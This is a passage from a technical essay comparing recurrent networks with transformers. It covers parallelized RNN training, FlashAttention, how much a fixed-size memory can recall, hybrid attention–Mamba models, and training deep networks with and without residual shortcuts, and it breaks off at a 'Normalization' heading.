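The second finds corrections δₗ, on the approximation that f is a straight line near the current guess, with slope Jₗ:

δₗ = Jₗ × δₗ₋₁ + rₗ

This is a linear recurrence, so a parallel scan can solve it.

As a small example, suppose the update is f(h, x) = x + h²/4, the starting state is 0, and the input is 1 at each of three positions. Computed in order, the states are 1, 1.25 and 1.3906. The method instead starts by guessing 1 for all three. With that guess, the second and third equations are each off by 0.25, and the slope of f in h, which is h/2, is 0.5. The corrections are therefore 0, 0.25 and 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.375. The new guess is 1, 1.25 and 1.375, and the next round gives the exact states.

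A chain of three is too short to show whether the method saves any time. Newton's method always reaches the exact answer after as many rounds as there are tokens, but running that many rounds would be no faster than going in order. Danieli and colleagues found that three rounds were enough for their networks, before and after training, and that the length of the text made very little difference. They warn that this isn't guaranteed for other recurrent designs. The backward pass is easier because it is already linear, so it takes a single scan.

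The fastest parallel version was up to 665 times as fast as applying the same network one step at a time. Transformers were still the quickest to train. With 7 billion parameters, a training step took 520 milliseconds for the transformer, 613 for the adapted GRU and 715 for the adapted LSTM.

### How the adapted networks performed

Danieli and colleagues had to simplify the networks first. In an ordinary LSTM, every slot of the memory can influence every other slot at the next step, so Jₗ is a large matrix. Combining two steps means multiplying two such matrices, which takes about a billion multiplications if there are a thousand slots. So they made each slot depend only on its own past (in the LSTM, on the previous values of its two parts, c and h). Information from different slots mixes only in the layers between the recurrent ones.

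Their LSTM also ties the input gate to the forget gate, so that one is always 1 minus the other. This variant already existed, but it can't count the way Weiss and colleagues found the standard LSTM does, because that method needs both gates at 1.

They then trained language models at four sizes and compared them with a transformer and with Mamba2, a later version of Mamba. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

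| Parameters | Transformer | Adapted GRU | Adapted LSTM | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 17.00 | 18.56 | 18.40 | 16.49 |
| 1 billion | 12.90 | 13.20 | 13.11 | 12.26 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.97 | 10.92 | 10.87 | 10.13 |
| 7 billion | 9.55 | 9.19 | 9.16 | 8.62 |

At 400 million parameters, both nonlinear networks were clearly behind the transformer. The LSTM's perplexity was 8% higher than the transformer's at that size but 4% lower at 7 billion parameters. If recurrence itself had increasingly held these networks back as they grew, one would expect the LSTM to have fallen further behind.

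I would not read much into the lead at 7 billion, however.

The recurrent networks trained more smoothly than the transformer and Mamba2 at that size, so part of the gap may come from a poor transformer run. The texts were only 2,048 tokens long, which favors a network with a fixed-size memory. At equal size and equal data, the recurrent models took 18% to 38% longer per step than the transformer.

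The scores on standard tests are less consistent than the perplexities. On MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, all four 7-billion-parameter models scored between 23% and 27%. Guessing gives 25%, so these results are almost useless for judging ability. Other tests were more informative. At 2.9 billion parameters, the adapted networks had slightly lower perplexity than the transformer but scored about ten points lower on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. At 7 billion, with ten worked examples in the prompt, they scored slightly higher than the transformer.

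Danieli and colleagues also ran small tests on single layers to measure what the nonlinear update adds. One task was to tell whether a string of 100 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The adapted GRU and LSTM got every case right, while a transformer layer and a Mamba2 layer did little better than guessing. But the 7-billion-parameter language models had a cap on the size of their recurrent weights to prevent overflow on long texts, and a cap of this kind interfered with the odd-or-even task. These models may therefore lack the ability shown in the small test.

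ParaRNN is a good test because Newton's method changes how the chip computes the hidden states but not the states themselves, up to rounding. The same models could have been trained one step at a time, only more slowly. On this obstacle, the result favors the constraint view. However, the model that caught up was a modern one with an LSTM-like part inside it. ParaRNN took the general layout of a transformer, replaced attention with the recurrent network, and added a short convolution and a gated normalization step from Mamba. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a stack of ordinary LSTMs from 2016 would have done with the same speedup.

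### FlashAttention: the same function, computed faster

FlashAttention is a cleaner case because it didn't require simplifying the network. It computes attention with far less movement of data and gives the same result as the standard method, apart from rounding. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *FlashAttention* after noticing that most of the time in computing attention went to reading and writing memory.

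A GPU has a large main memory and a small, much faster memory on the chip. On Nvidia's A100, the main memory holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and transfers up to 2 terabytes a second. The on-chip memory holds about 20 megabytes and transfers roughly 19 terabytes a second. Standard attention computes a score for every pair of positions and writes the whole table of scores to main memory. It then reads the table back to apply softmax, writes out the resulting weights, and reads them in again to average the values. For a text of 16,384 tokens, the table has 268 million entries and takes up half a gigabyte for a single head at 16-bit precision.

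FlashAttention splits the table into blocks that fit on the chip and never writes the whole of it to main memory. Softmax makes this difficult because it divides by a total over all positions, so FlashAttention keeps a running maximum and a running total, and rescales the total whenever it finds a larger score.

In the earlier sentence, the scaled scores at "river" were 3 for "dogs", 1 for "river" and 0 for the other three words. The first block, "The dogs", has a maximum of 3 and a total of e⁻³ + 1, or 1.05. The second block, "by the river", has a maximum of 1 and a total of e⁻¹ + e⁻¹ + 1, or 1.74. To put the second total on the same scale as the first, the program multiplies it by e^(1−3), which gives 0.23. The combined total is 1.28, so "dogs" gets 1/1.28, or 78%, the same as before.

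For the backward pass, FlashAttention recomputes the scores instead of storing them. It therefore does more arithmetic than the standard method but finishes much sooner. Dao and colleagues measured both on a medium-sized GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with texts of 1,024 tokens:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
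| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

By a count of operations, FlashAttention is a step backward. The gain is entirely in how well the work suits the chip.

FlashAttention's memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text, while standard attention's grows with the square of the length, so FlashAttention made longer texts practical. A small GPT-2 with FlashAttention and a context of 4,096 tokens trained in 3.6 days and reached a perplexity of 17.5. With the fastest earlier software and a context of 1,024 tokens, the same model took 4.7 days and reached 18.2. In a test on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, a model had to identify which articles the applicants said had been violated. Its score rose from 72.2 with 512 tokens to 80.7 with 8,192.

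The most striking result was on Path-X, a test built to be hard for models with short contexts. The model receives a 128-by-128-pixel image one pixel at a time, as a sequence of 16,384 items, and has to decide whether a path connects two marked points. Every earlier transformer had run out of memory or done no better than chance (50%). A transformer with FlashAttention scored 61.4%. Dao and colleagues also reported 63.1% on Path-256, a version with 65,536 pixels, but they used a variant of FlashAttention that skips parts of the score table and so computes a different function.

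Dao and colleagues had reason to call their modest score of 61.4% a new capability, since no transformer had managed it before. But their model used the same function that Vaswani and colleagues had written down in 2017, and the standard method would have done as well with enough memory. A purely practical improvement can therefore produce an ability for the first time. When an ability first appears after a change of architecture, that is weak evidence, on its own, that the older architecture was incapable of it.

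FlashAttention's arithmetic still grows with the square of the sequence length, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes in its survey of attention methods. The code also has to be adapted to the hardware. FlashAttention-2 spread the work more evenly across the chip, but Shah and colleagues found that it used only 35% of an H100's capacity. Their FlashAttention-3 reached 75%, largely by computing exponentials for one block while the chip multiplied matrices for another. Exponentials are a bottleneck because the H100 can compute only 3.9 trillion of them a second.

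FlashAttention-4 followed in 2026 for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) report a competing version that is 7.3% faster on average, though slightly slower in the forward pass of masked attention, the kind that language models use. *FLAMIA* (2026) starts from a 4-bit variant of FlashAttention-4, which rounds so coarsely that it computes the same function only approximately.

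Specialists had to write a good deal of low-level code for each of these versions, and each was written for one generation of chips. They have done much less of this work for recurrent networks, and ParaRNN's fastest version needed its own hand-written GPU code before it could compete. Hooker's lottery extends to software, because a measured difference in speed between two architectures partly reflects how much work people have put into each.

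## Access to earlier text

Training a recurrent network in parallel doesn't fix the problem Amodei describes, that an LSTM cannot reach back over the whole context. The hidden state stays the same size and must hold everything the network will use from earlier text.

### How much a fixed state can hold

Suppose a network reads a string of random tokens and then has to repeat it exactly. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so specifying each token in the string takes log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6 bits. A hidden state of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each has 16,384 bits, which is enough for 1,049 tokens.

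This limit follows from counting. A state of b bits can take 2ᵇ different values, and once the text has ended, the network's output depends only on the state. The network can therefore produce at most 2ᵇ different copies, regardless of how many weights it has or how long it trains. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) states this as a theorem: for random strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, the chance of an error is at least 1 − 2ᵇ/Dᴸ. With 1,049 tokens, the state above could in principle support a perfect copy every time. With 1,050, the network can copy at most about one string in 15,000 correctly, and with 1,051, one in 760 million.

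Ordinary text takes less space to store because much of it is predictable. A model with a loss of 2 nats per token can encode it in about 2.9 bits per token, so with ideal compression the same state could hold about 5,700 tokens. Compression doesn't help with random names and numbers.

A transformer's memory grows with the length of the text, because it stores a key and a value for every token in every layer. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues trained a transformer with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers for *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024). These dimensions imply 262,144 stored numbers per token, or half a megabyte at 16 bits each, so a text of 4,096 tokens takes up about 2 gigabytes. Half a megabyte is far more than the 16 or so bits needed to specify a token, but the model doesn't have to discard information about earlier tokens to store new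 ones.

The counting argument applies to any model with a limited memory of the text, including a transformer that discards its older keys and values. For this reason, *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) classifies such transformers as recurrent networks.

Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings. Their proof uses a transformer that takes the last n tokens it has written, finds the same n tokens in the original, and outputs the token that follows them there. Suppose it is copying "the dog chased the cat" and has just written the second "the". With n = 1, it would find two matches and couldn't choose between "dog" and "cat". With n = 2, it looks for "chased the" and finds only one match. The first layer gives each position a code for the tokens leading up to it, and the second attends to the position with the matching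 code. The method can fail only if a sequence of n tokens occurs twice. For 300 random letters and n = 5, the chance of a repeat is below 300²/26⁵, or about 0.8%.

### The bottleneck in translation

In the neural translation systems of 2014, one recurrent network usually encoded the source sentence as a single fixed-size vector, and a second network wrote the translation from that vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, conjectured that this vector was a bottleneck.

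Their alternative kept the first network's state at every source word. Before each word of the translation, a small network scored all these states against the second network's current state. Softmax turned the scores into weights, as in a transformer's attention, and the second network received the weighted average of the states.

Bahdanau and colleagues trained translation systems with and without attention on the same English and French text, for about five days each. When the training sentences had up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 17.82 to 26.75. Even an attention system trained on sentences of at most 30 words scored 21.50, higher than the 50-word system without attention. Scores for the systems without attention fell steeply on long sentences, while the 50-word attention system showed no decline even on sentences of 50 words or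 more.

In one example, the source sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The system without attention translated the first half correctly but ended with a French phrase meaning "depending on his state of health", which kept the general subject but lost the details. The comparison slightly favors attention, because the system with attention also had an extra network that read the source sentence backward.

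Yet the vector had plenty of room for these sentences. Encoding fifty words from a vocabulary of 30,000, the size Bahdanau and colleagues used, takes about 740 bits, and a vector of 1,000 16-bit numbers holds 16,000. So the bottleneck can't have been the one in the theorem. Training had failed to find a way to store the sentence in the vector and recover it.

### How far back LSTMs read

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, found a similar loss of detail in LSTM language models. They removed or scrambled parts of the earlier text when testing trained models. With only the last 150 tokens of newspaper text, or 250 tokens of Wikipedia, perplexity was about 1% higher than with all the preceding text. Shuffling all the words more than 50 tokens back made no difference, but replacing them with random words did. The models had retained roughly what the distant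 text was about, but not the order of its words.

The amount of context the LSTM used depended on the word it was predicting. It used only about the last ten tokens to predict a determiner such as "the", while having more than 200 helped it predict rare words. The LSTM could reproduce words from nearby text on its own, but for words that occurred only further back it relied heavily on a cache, an added component that records earlier words and lets the model copy them.

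Khandelwal and colleagues also varied the size of the hidden state, the number of layers and several training settings. These changes affected perplexity but not the useful length of context, which is evidence against the view that a larger state is all an LSTM needs. However, the two training sets had only 0.9 million and 2.1 million tokens, which may be too few for a model to learn how distant words matter.

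Transformers make better use of distant text than LSTMs do. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that a transformer's loss falls approximately as a power of the token's position in a context of 1,024 tokens, so later tokens keep getting easier to predict. It also reports that transformers learn short-range patterns first and longer-range ones only later in training. If LSTMs learn in the same order, the small training sets used by Khandelwal and colleagues would have made LSTMs seem especially limited in their use of distant text.

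### Copying and looking things up

Jelassi and colleagues tested whether their theorem describes what happens in training. They trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. They also trained an LSTM with only 40 million parameters, because they could not get larger ones to train well. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model. The LSTM learned to copy shorter strings, but never ones of 300 letters.

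In a second experiment, every model learned to copy strings of up to 50 tokens and was then tested on longer ones. The accuracy of the LSTM and Mamba dropped to zero almost at once. The transformers' accuracy declined more gradually, and one with a position code designed for this kind of lookup was nearly perfect up to 1,000 tokens. This transformer did use the method from the proof, since its accuracy held up when a sequence of up to four tokens occurred twice in a string but fell when the repeated sequence had five or more.

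In the most informative test, the models received a string and a short key from it and had to output the tokens that followed the key. Only the position of the key changed. When it came after the string, the recurrent models did badly on strings longer than those in training. When it came first, they handled longer strings perfectly and beat some of the transformers. A recurrent network that sees the key first needs very little memory, because it can ignore everything in the string except the key and the tokens that follow it. If the key comes last, the network has to store the whole string because it might need any part of it.

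Models trained on ordinary text showed the same weakness. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data. In one test, the models had to find one person's number in a made-up phone book included in the prompt. When the book had 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia, with 410 million parameters, did better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. Yet at equal size the Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity, which means they predicted text slightly better on average.

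### Recall and the loss gap

A model can have good perplexity and poor recall because few tokens depend on recall. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) measured the share that do. They trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same data. The models included transformers and three of the best alternatives at the time, H3, Hyena and RWKV, which replace attention with gates and convolutions.

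To find tokens that call for recall, Arora and colleagues looked for pairs of tokens that had already occurred in the same text but were rare in the training data. If a text mentions Tim Rice and later says "Tim" again, the second "Rice" is such a token. These made up 6.4% of all tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap in perplexity between the transformers and the other models. The results for models with about 360 million parameters show how concentrated the gap was:

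| Model | Perplexity, all tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |

On the other 93.6% of tokens, RWKV was slightly better than the transformer. Greater size didn't make up for the weakness in recall. A transformer with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41 on recall tokens, compared with 3.43 for a Hyena model with twenty times as many parameters.

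This surprised Arora and colleagues, because H3 and Hyena had passed artificial tests of recall. Those tests required recalling one item per text, from a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Real text requires many recalls, at unpredictable distances, from a large vocabulary. In a harder test with these features, a two-layer transformer with 64-number vectors succeeded at every length up to 512 tokens. The gated convolutions scored above 90% only when their vectors had at least as many numbers as the text had tokens.

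Arora and colleagues then added attention to three layers of a simple gated-convolution model, but applied it only at tokens that had already appeared in the text. Overall perplexity fell from 11.01 to 9.54, close to the transformer's 9.44. Applying attention at random tokens instead raised it to 12.94. The model therefore needed only a little attention, at the places that required recall. The shortfall in recall may be smaller for LSTMs and Mamba, because an LSTM's gates and Mamba's updates respond to the text, whereas the filters in gated-convolution models are fixed by their weights.

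### Mamba at eight billion parameters

Waleffe and colleagues made the comparison at a more realistic scale. They trained a transformer and a Mamba-2 model, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. They also trained a hybrid of Mamba-2 layers and a few attention layers, and used texts of 4,096 tokens to train all three models.

| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
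|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 standard tasks | 53.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |
| MMLU exam questions, with five examples | 50.1 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| Average of 9 long-document tasks | 40.7 | 34.3 | 40.8 |
| Average of 13 artificial retrieval and tracking tasks | 77.6 | 52.1 | 82.0 |

Mamba-2 nearly tied the transformer on MMLU only after more training. After 1.1 trillion tokens, another Mamba-2 model had scored 29% and the transformer 46%, although the Mamba-2 model seems to have had as much knowledge. The two scored practically the same when the test dropped the lettered options and measured the probability each model assigned to the text of each answer. The recurrent model had trouble connecting an answer with its letter, and more training largely fixed this, as the constraint view would predict.

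Mamba-2 still had trouble looking up numbers in phone books after more training. The transformer answered almost perfectly up to its full context length of 4,096 tokens. Mamba-2 became unreliable after about 500 tokens when trained on the smaller dataset, and it still failed beyond about 1,000 when trained on the larger one. Its wrong answers usually had several correct digits in the right places, which Waleffe and colleagues call fuzzy memory. Putting the name before the phone book helped but didn't solve the problem.

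A shortage of bits can't explain this either. Mamba-2's published dimensions imply a state of about 59 million numbers across its 56 layers, or 940 million bits at 16-bit precision. That is about 100,000 times the roughly 9,000 bits needed to store a 500-token phone book.

The way these models write to their state is a better explanation. The simplest case is linear attention, which drops the softmax from attention. This lets the model add every key-value pair into one fixed-size table, so linear attention is a form of recurrence. Mamba-2's update is similar, except that old contents also fade.

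Suppose the keys have two entries and each value is a single number. The model stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) by adding 5 × (1, 0) to its state, and stores the value 3 under (0, 1) in the same way. The state is now (5, 3). To look up (1, 0), the model takes its dot product with the state and gets 5, the correct value. The model then stores the value 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8), and the state becomes (11, 11). Looking up (1, 0) now gives 11 instead of 5, because the dot product of the first and third keys is not zero.

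Ordinary attention keeps the three keys separate. If training has scaled the scores up by a factor of ten, they are 10, 0 and 6. Softmax then puts 98% of the weight on the first key, and the answer is 5.1.

If each key is 128 numbers long, at most 128 keys can be free of overlap, so the table can hold only 128 items without interference. Beyond that, every lookup returns a mixture of the right value and others. A model with many layers and well-chosen keys can do better, but it has to learn how. The state's capacity in bits therefore greatly overestimates how much the model can look up in it.

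### Why writing out steps doesn't help

Wen and colleagues prove that if a recurrent network's memory grows more slowly than the text, then for long enough texts it can't reliably report the token at a given position, or the token that followed a given one. This holds even with a chain of thought, however many intermediate steps the network writes out before it answers.

To see why, imagine one person runs the network on the text and passes the final state to a second person, who knows the question. The second person can let the network write any amount, but everything it writes about the text has to come from the state. Since the question could concern any position in the text, the state would have to contain all of it. Wen and colleagues point out that their theorem still allows some retrieval, but the length of text a network can search grows at most in proportion to the size of its state.

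Some tasks require retrieval even though they don't appear to. One is deciding from a list of connections whether a network of points is a tree, meaning that exactly one path joins any two points. Wen and colleagues trained small Mamba models and transformers to do this by writing out their steps. As the number of points rose from 16 to 64, Mamba's accuracy fell quickly, and the transformers did consistently better.

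Adding a single transformer layer at the end of the recurrent network removed the gap, both in theory and in these experiments. So did letting the network write a search query, which an ordinary program then ran on the earlier text. With the search program, all the models were almost perfect. The program uses no attention, so the recurrent network had lacked access to the stored text, and attention is one of several ways to provide it. The search program isn't a practical remedy yet, because there is no training data for teaching models to use one.

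Wen and colleagues also checked that text length alone didn't cause the difficulty. They asked a transformer, a Mamba model and a hybrid questions that required information from two paragraphs, and added up to six irrelevant paragraphs to the text. When the paragraphs were in random order, adding irrelevant ones reduced Mamba's accuracy the most. When the two useful paragraphs always came last, the accuracy of all three models stayed stable, even though the texts were just as long.

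### Hybrids that keep a few attention layers

The hybrid in Waleffe and colleagues' comparison had 24 Mamba-2 layers, 28 feed-forward layers and only 4 attention layers. They chose this mixture after trials with smaller models, in which loss was lowest when about 8% of the layers used attention and rose when more did.

With four attention layers, the hybrid could look up entries perfectly in a phone book of up to 5,500 tokens, somewhat longer than the texts it had trained on. A version trained further on long texts did so at more than 150,000 tokens. The hybrid's memory still grows with the text, but it stores about 8,000 numbers per token, 1/32 as many as the transformer. Having fewer attention layers cuts the number by a factor of eight, and sharing keys and values between heads, which a transformer can also do, cuts it by another factor of four.

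The results on long documents were mixed. After both models had trained further on texts of 16,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 12 points higher than the transformer on the artificial retrieval and tracking tasks but about one point lower on the nine tasks with natural documents. The deficit came mainly from questions that drew on several documents, such as those in HotpotQA, where the hybrid scored 42 and the transformer 49. Waleffe and colleagues suspect that irrelevant documents interfere with the recurrent layers, which have to process them before the question.

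Many developers have since adopted the design, including those of the Kimi, Nemotron and Qwen model families. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) gives the proportions for three recent or smaller hybrids, which the table sets beside the earlier one:

| Model | Recurrent layers per attention layer | Reach of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of Waleffe and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 6 | whole text |
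| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 3 | whole text |
| Granite-4.0-H, 1 billion | 9 | whole text |
| RecurrentGemma, 2 billion | 2 | last 2,048 tokens |

RecurrentGemma has the largest share of attention, but its total memory is still limited, so the counting argument fully applies to it. The share of attention layers therefore matters less than whether any of them can access the whole text. According to *Shifting Mechanisms*, the long-context gains that lead developers to build hybrids are mainly computational. Developers use recurrent layers because they need less computation, and keep some attention because recall is worse without it.

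Studies of how hybrids work support this. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) cites several findings that long-range recall depends disproportionately on a subset of attention layers, while recurrent layers can replace most of the other attention layers with little loss. It also examines how fine-tuning on chains of thought can damage this recall without any change to the architecture. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the recurrent layers also contribute to retrieval, by constructing the query that the attention layers use to search the text.

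Researchers are still improving the recurrent part. *Mamba-3* (2026) introduces a more expressive update and reports strong language modeling results, both for the model alone and in hybrids. The earlier Mamba models demonstrated that good average results like these don't show whether a model can find a phone number in earlier text.

### Training a fixed state to remember

Hybrids catch up by using attention, so a better test of the constraint view would leave attention out and change only the training. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) does this with several recent forms of linear attention, including the one in the Kimi models.

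After standard training, these models were particularly weak at matching a sequence and continuing it, which copying requires. A representative linear-attention model couldn't copy reliably from its context, but after fine-tuning on copying, it reproduced long passages accurately. Measurements of how recall grows with state size predicted that one layer of a full-sized language model could retrieve thousands of associations from a text of 16,000 tokens.

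Changes to language-model training then closed the gap in loss on long-distance recall tokens, the type that Arora and colleagues had singled out, but made language modeling slightly worse in general. The fixed state had been able to support much better recall all along, but training on ordinary text had not taught the models to use it. Exact recall helps predict few tokens in ordinary text, so this training does little to improve recall in a model for which it is hard to learn.

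This result is the best support for the constraint view on memory, but the attention model used for comparison had received only standard training. The same special training might improve it too.

### A limit that is real but distant

A proof supports the added-power view here. A network with a fixed-size state can't copy random text beyond a certain length, no matter how much data or training it gets. A transformer whose memory grows with the text has no such limit, as long as its context window and the available hardware are large enough.

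However, the proof sets the limit for Waleffe and colleagues' Mamba-2 model at more than 50 million random tokens, and the model failed on phone books of about a thousand tokens. Nearly all the shortfall that researchers have measured occurs far below the proven limit. It arises because exact recall is hard to learn when items in the model's state interfere with each other. Better training or a few attention layers can reduce that difficulty.

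LSTMs are in a worse position than Mamba because enlarging their state takes so many weights. Each slot of a standard LSTM's memory can influence all the others, so doubling the number of slots quadruples the number of weights that connect them. A single LSTM layer with 59 million slots would need more than 10¹⁶ of these weights. Linear attention and Mamba-2 avoid this by building a large table from the products of short vectors, which takes no extra weights for each slot. An LSTM with a memory as large as Mamba-2's therefore could not be built with any realistic resources, but this obstacle could be removed without adopting attention.

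## Making deep networks trainable

A network with enough memory can still fail to learn, because the training signal may not reach all of its weights. To adjust a weight in an early layer, the training program computes the gradient, which is how much a small change to that weight would affect the loss. The effect passes through every later layer, and each layer multiplies it by some factor. In the simplest case, the gradient is therefore a product with one factor per layer. With 100 layers and a factor of 0.9, the product is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and the early layers barely change. With a factor of 1.1, the product is about 14,000, and a single update can ruin the weights. Researchers call these the vanishing and exploding gradient problems.

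A recurrent network has these problems even with only one layer, because each step through the text adds another factor. In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) proposed a simple remedy for exploding gradients. When the gradient's length exceeds a set limit, the program shortens it to the limit and keeps its direction. This doesn't cure vanishing gradients, because the gradient is the sum of effects over short and long distances, and lengthening the sum can't restore the long-distance part.

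The LSTM was an earlier remedy for vanishing gradients. In its update, cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ, the forget gate fₜ is the only factor that multiplies the old memory cₜ₋₁. The original LSTM had no forget gate and carried its memory forward with a fixed weight of 1, which *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes as a solution to the vanishing gradient problem. With the gate, the gradient along this memory path shrinks at the same rate as the memory, so the gate determines both how long the memory lasts and how far back in the sequence training can reach.

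So the LSTM, which the transformer replaced, had itself removed an obstacle to training, though there were other ways to remove it. According to the same review, Martens and Sutskever successfully trained recurrent networks in 2011 by using a more elaborate optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights. This agrees with what Collins and colleagues found, that plain recurrent networks store as much per weight as LSTMs but are harder to train.

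### Residual connections

In a transformer, the gradient also has to pass through the stack of layers. Vaswani and colleagues put a residual connection, or shortcut, around each attention step and each feed-forward step. If x is the input and F(x) is what the step computes, the output is

y = x + F(x)

The factor for this step is 1 plus the slope of F. If the slopes are all between −0.01 and 0.01, the product of these factors over 100 steps stays between about 0.37 and 2.7. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) points out that this is not specific to transformers.

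The design came from image recognition. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared networks trained on ImageNet with and without shortcuts. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. The shortcuts added no weights and no arithmetic except the addition of x. The table gives the error rates on images outside the training set.

| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
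|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| Residual network | 27.88% | 25.03% |

The deeper plain network also had a higher error on the training images, so overfitting doesn't explain its worse results. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of smaller images, a 56-layer plain network had a higher training error than a 20-layer one, and the error of a 110-layer plain network stayed above 60%. A 110-layer residual network had a test error of 6.43%.

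A lack of expressive power can't explain why the deeper plain network did worse than the shallower one. One could copy the trained 18-layer network into the 34-layer one and have the other 16 layers pass their input through unchanged. An ordinary layer can do this if its weight table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The step that sets negative numbers to zero then changes nothing, because the previous layer has already removed them. Some setting of the deeper network's weights would therefore have done at least as well as the shallower network, but training didn't find one. A shortcut makes it easy to pass the input through, because training only has to bring the weights in F to zero.

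This argument compares deep plain networks with shallow ones, so it doesn't prove that a plain network can do everything a residual one can. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) addresses this for simplified networks by rewriting the residual network as an equivalent plain network. Going from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss 3.54 times worse for the ordinary plain network and 1.51 times worse for the residual one.

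Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the reason their deep plain networks trained poorly. The networks used batch normalization, which keeps the numbers in each layer at a steady scale, and the gradients had healthy sizes. Training three times as long didn't solve the problem. They guessed that deep plain networks might converge exponentially slowly, but didn't explain why.

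### Training without the shortcuts

If shortcuts only remove a training obstacle, another way of removing it should work about as well. Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021) developed one such method, Deep Kernel Shaping, in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*. They argue that deep networks are hard to train because, before training, their outputs don't reflect how similar their inputs are.

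In a network with wide layers and random weights that sets negative results to zero, unrelated inputs become more alike with each layer. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 for exactly the same. Two inputs that start with a similarity of 0 reach 1/π, or about 0.32, after one layer, 0.49 after two, and about 0.996 after 100. The network then gives almost the same output for every input, which makes it very hard to train. Batch normalization may prevent this, but it doesn't obviously prevent the opposite failure, in which similar inputs produce outputs that look unrelated.

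Deep Kernel Shaping scales and shifts the input and output of the nonlinear function in each layer by amounts calculated from the structure of the whole network. The network can still compute the same set of functions. Martens and colleagues applied the method to a 101-layer residual network after removing its shortcuts and batch normalization. The modified network trained as fast on ImageNet as the standard version.

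That result required K-FAC or Shampoo, optimizers that are considerably more complex than ordinary gradient descent and do more work per update. Martens and colleagues measured speed in updates, so the comparison leaves out this extra work. With ordinary gradient descent, the networks without shortcuts trained more slowly than the standard one. Even with K-FAC, their accuracy on new images was a few percentage points lower. The reshaped functions mattered too, since networks without them did much worse with the better optimizer.

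The method also didn't cover attention, which averages information across positions. Without shortcuts, this averaging leaves all the positions with nearly the same vector. In a language model, the first position can attend only to itself. If the second position puts 75% of its attention on itself and 25% on the first, each layer shrinks the difference between them by a quarter, and after 36 layers only 0.003% of it is left. Normalization doesn't help, because it rescales each vector without making the vectors point in different directions.

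In *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, Bobby He, Martens and colleagues (2023) prevented this collapse by changing how attention starts out. In their best method, the query weights start at zero, so attention at first doesn't depend on the content of the text. Fixed adjustments to the attention scores and outputs keep the positions distinct, with nearby positions more alike than distant ones. The rest of the network is a fairly ordinary transformer, but the adjustments stay in place and slightly change which functions the network can compute.

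A standard 36-layer transformer without shortcuts got stuck at a training loss of about 7.5, even with normalization. The modified one trained well without shortcuts or normalization, but more slowly than a standard transformer with both. In a test on web text with 32 layers, it needed about five times as many updates to reach the same training loss. Greater depth eventually became useful too, as these training losses on Wikipedia text show:

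| Updates | 36 layers | 72 layers | 108 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 3.42 |
| 400,000 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 2.21 |

All of these runs used Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers. Stronger optimizers had closed a similar gap in speed in image networks, and recent work suggests that they also help with transformers. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) trained 24-layer language models without shortcuts, using carefully chosen starting weights and a variant of Shampoo. Across eight tests, the models performed comparably to a standard transformer, though slightly worse at full precision. They lost much less accuracy than the standard transformer when their numbers were rounded to a few bits each, because shortcuts tend to produce extreme values that are hard to round.

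*Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) reports in its survey of earlier work that training an image transformer fails catastrophically without the shortcuts around attention, while removing those around the feed-forward layers does only modest harm. *Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) proposes replacing softmax attention with a form that avoids the collapse, but that form doesn't work with the mask that language models need.

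### Normalization

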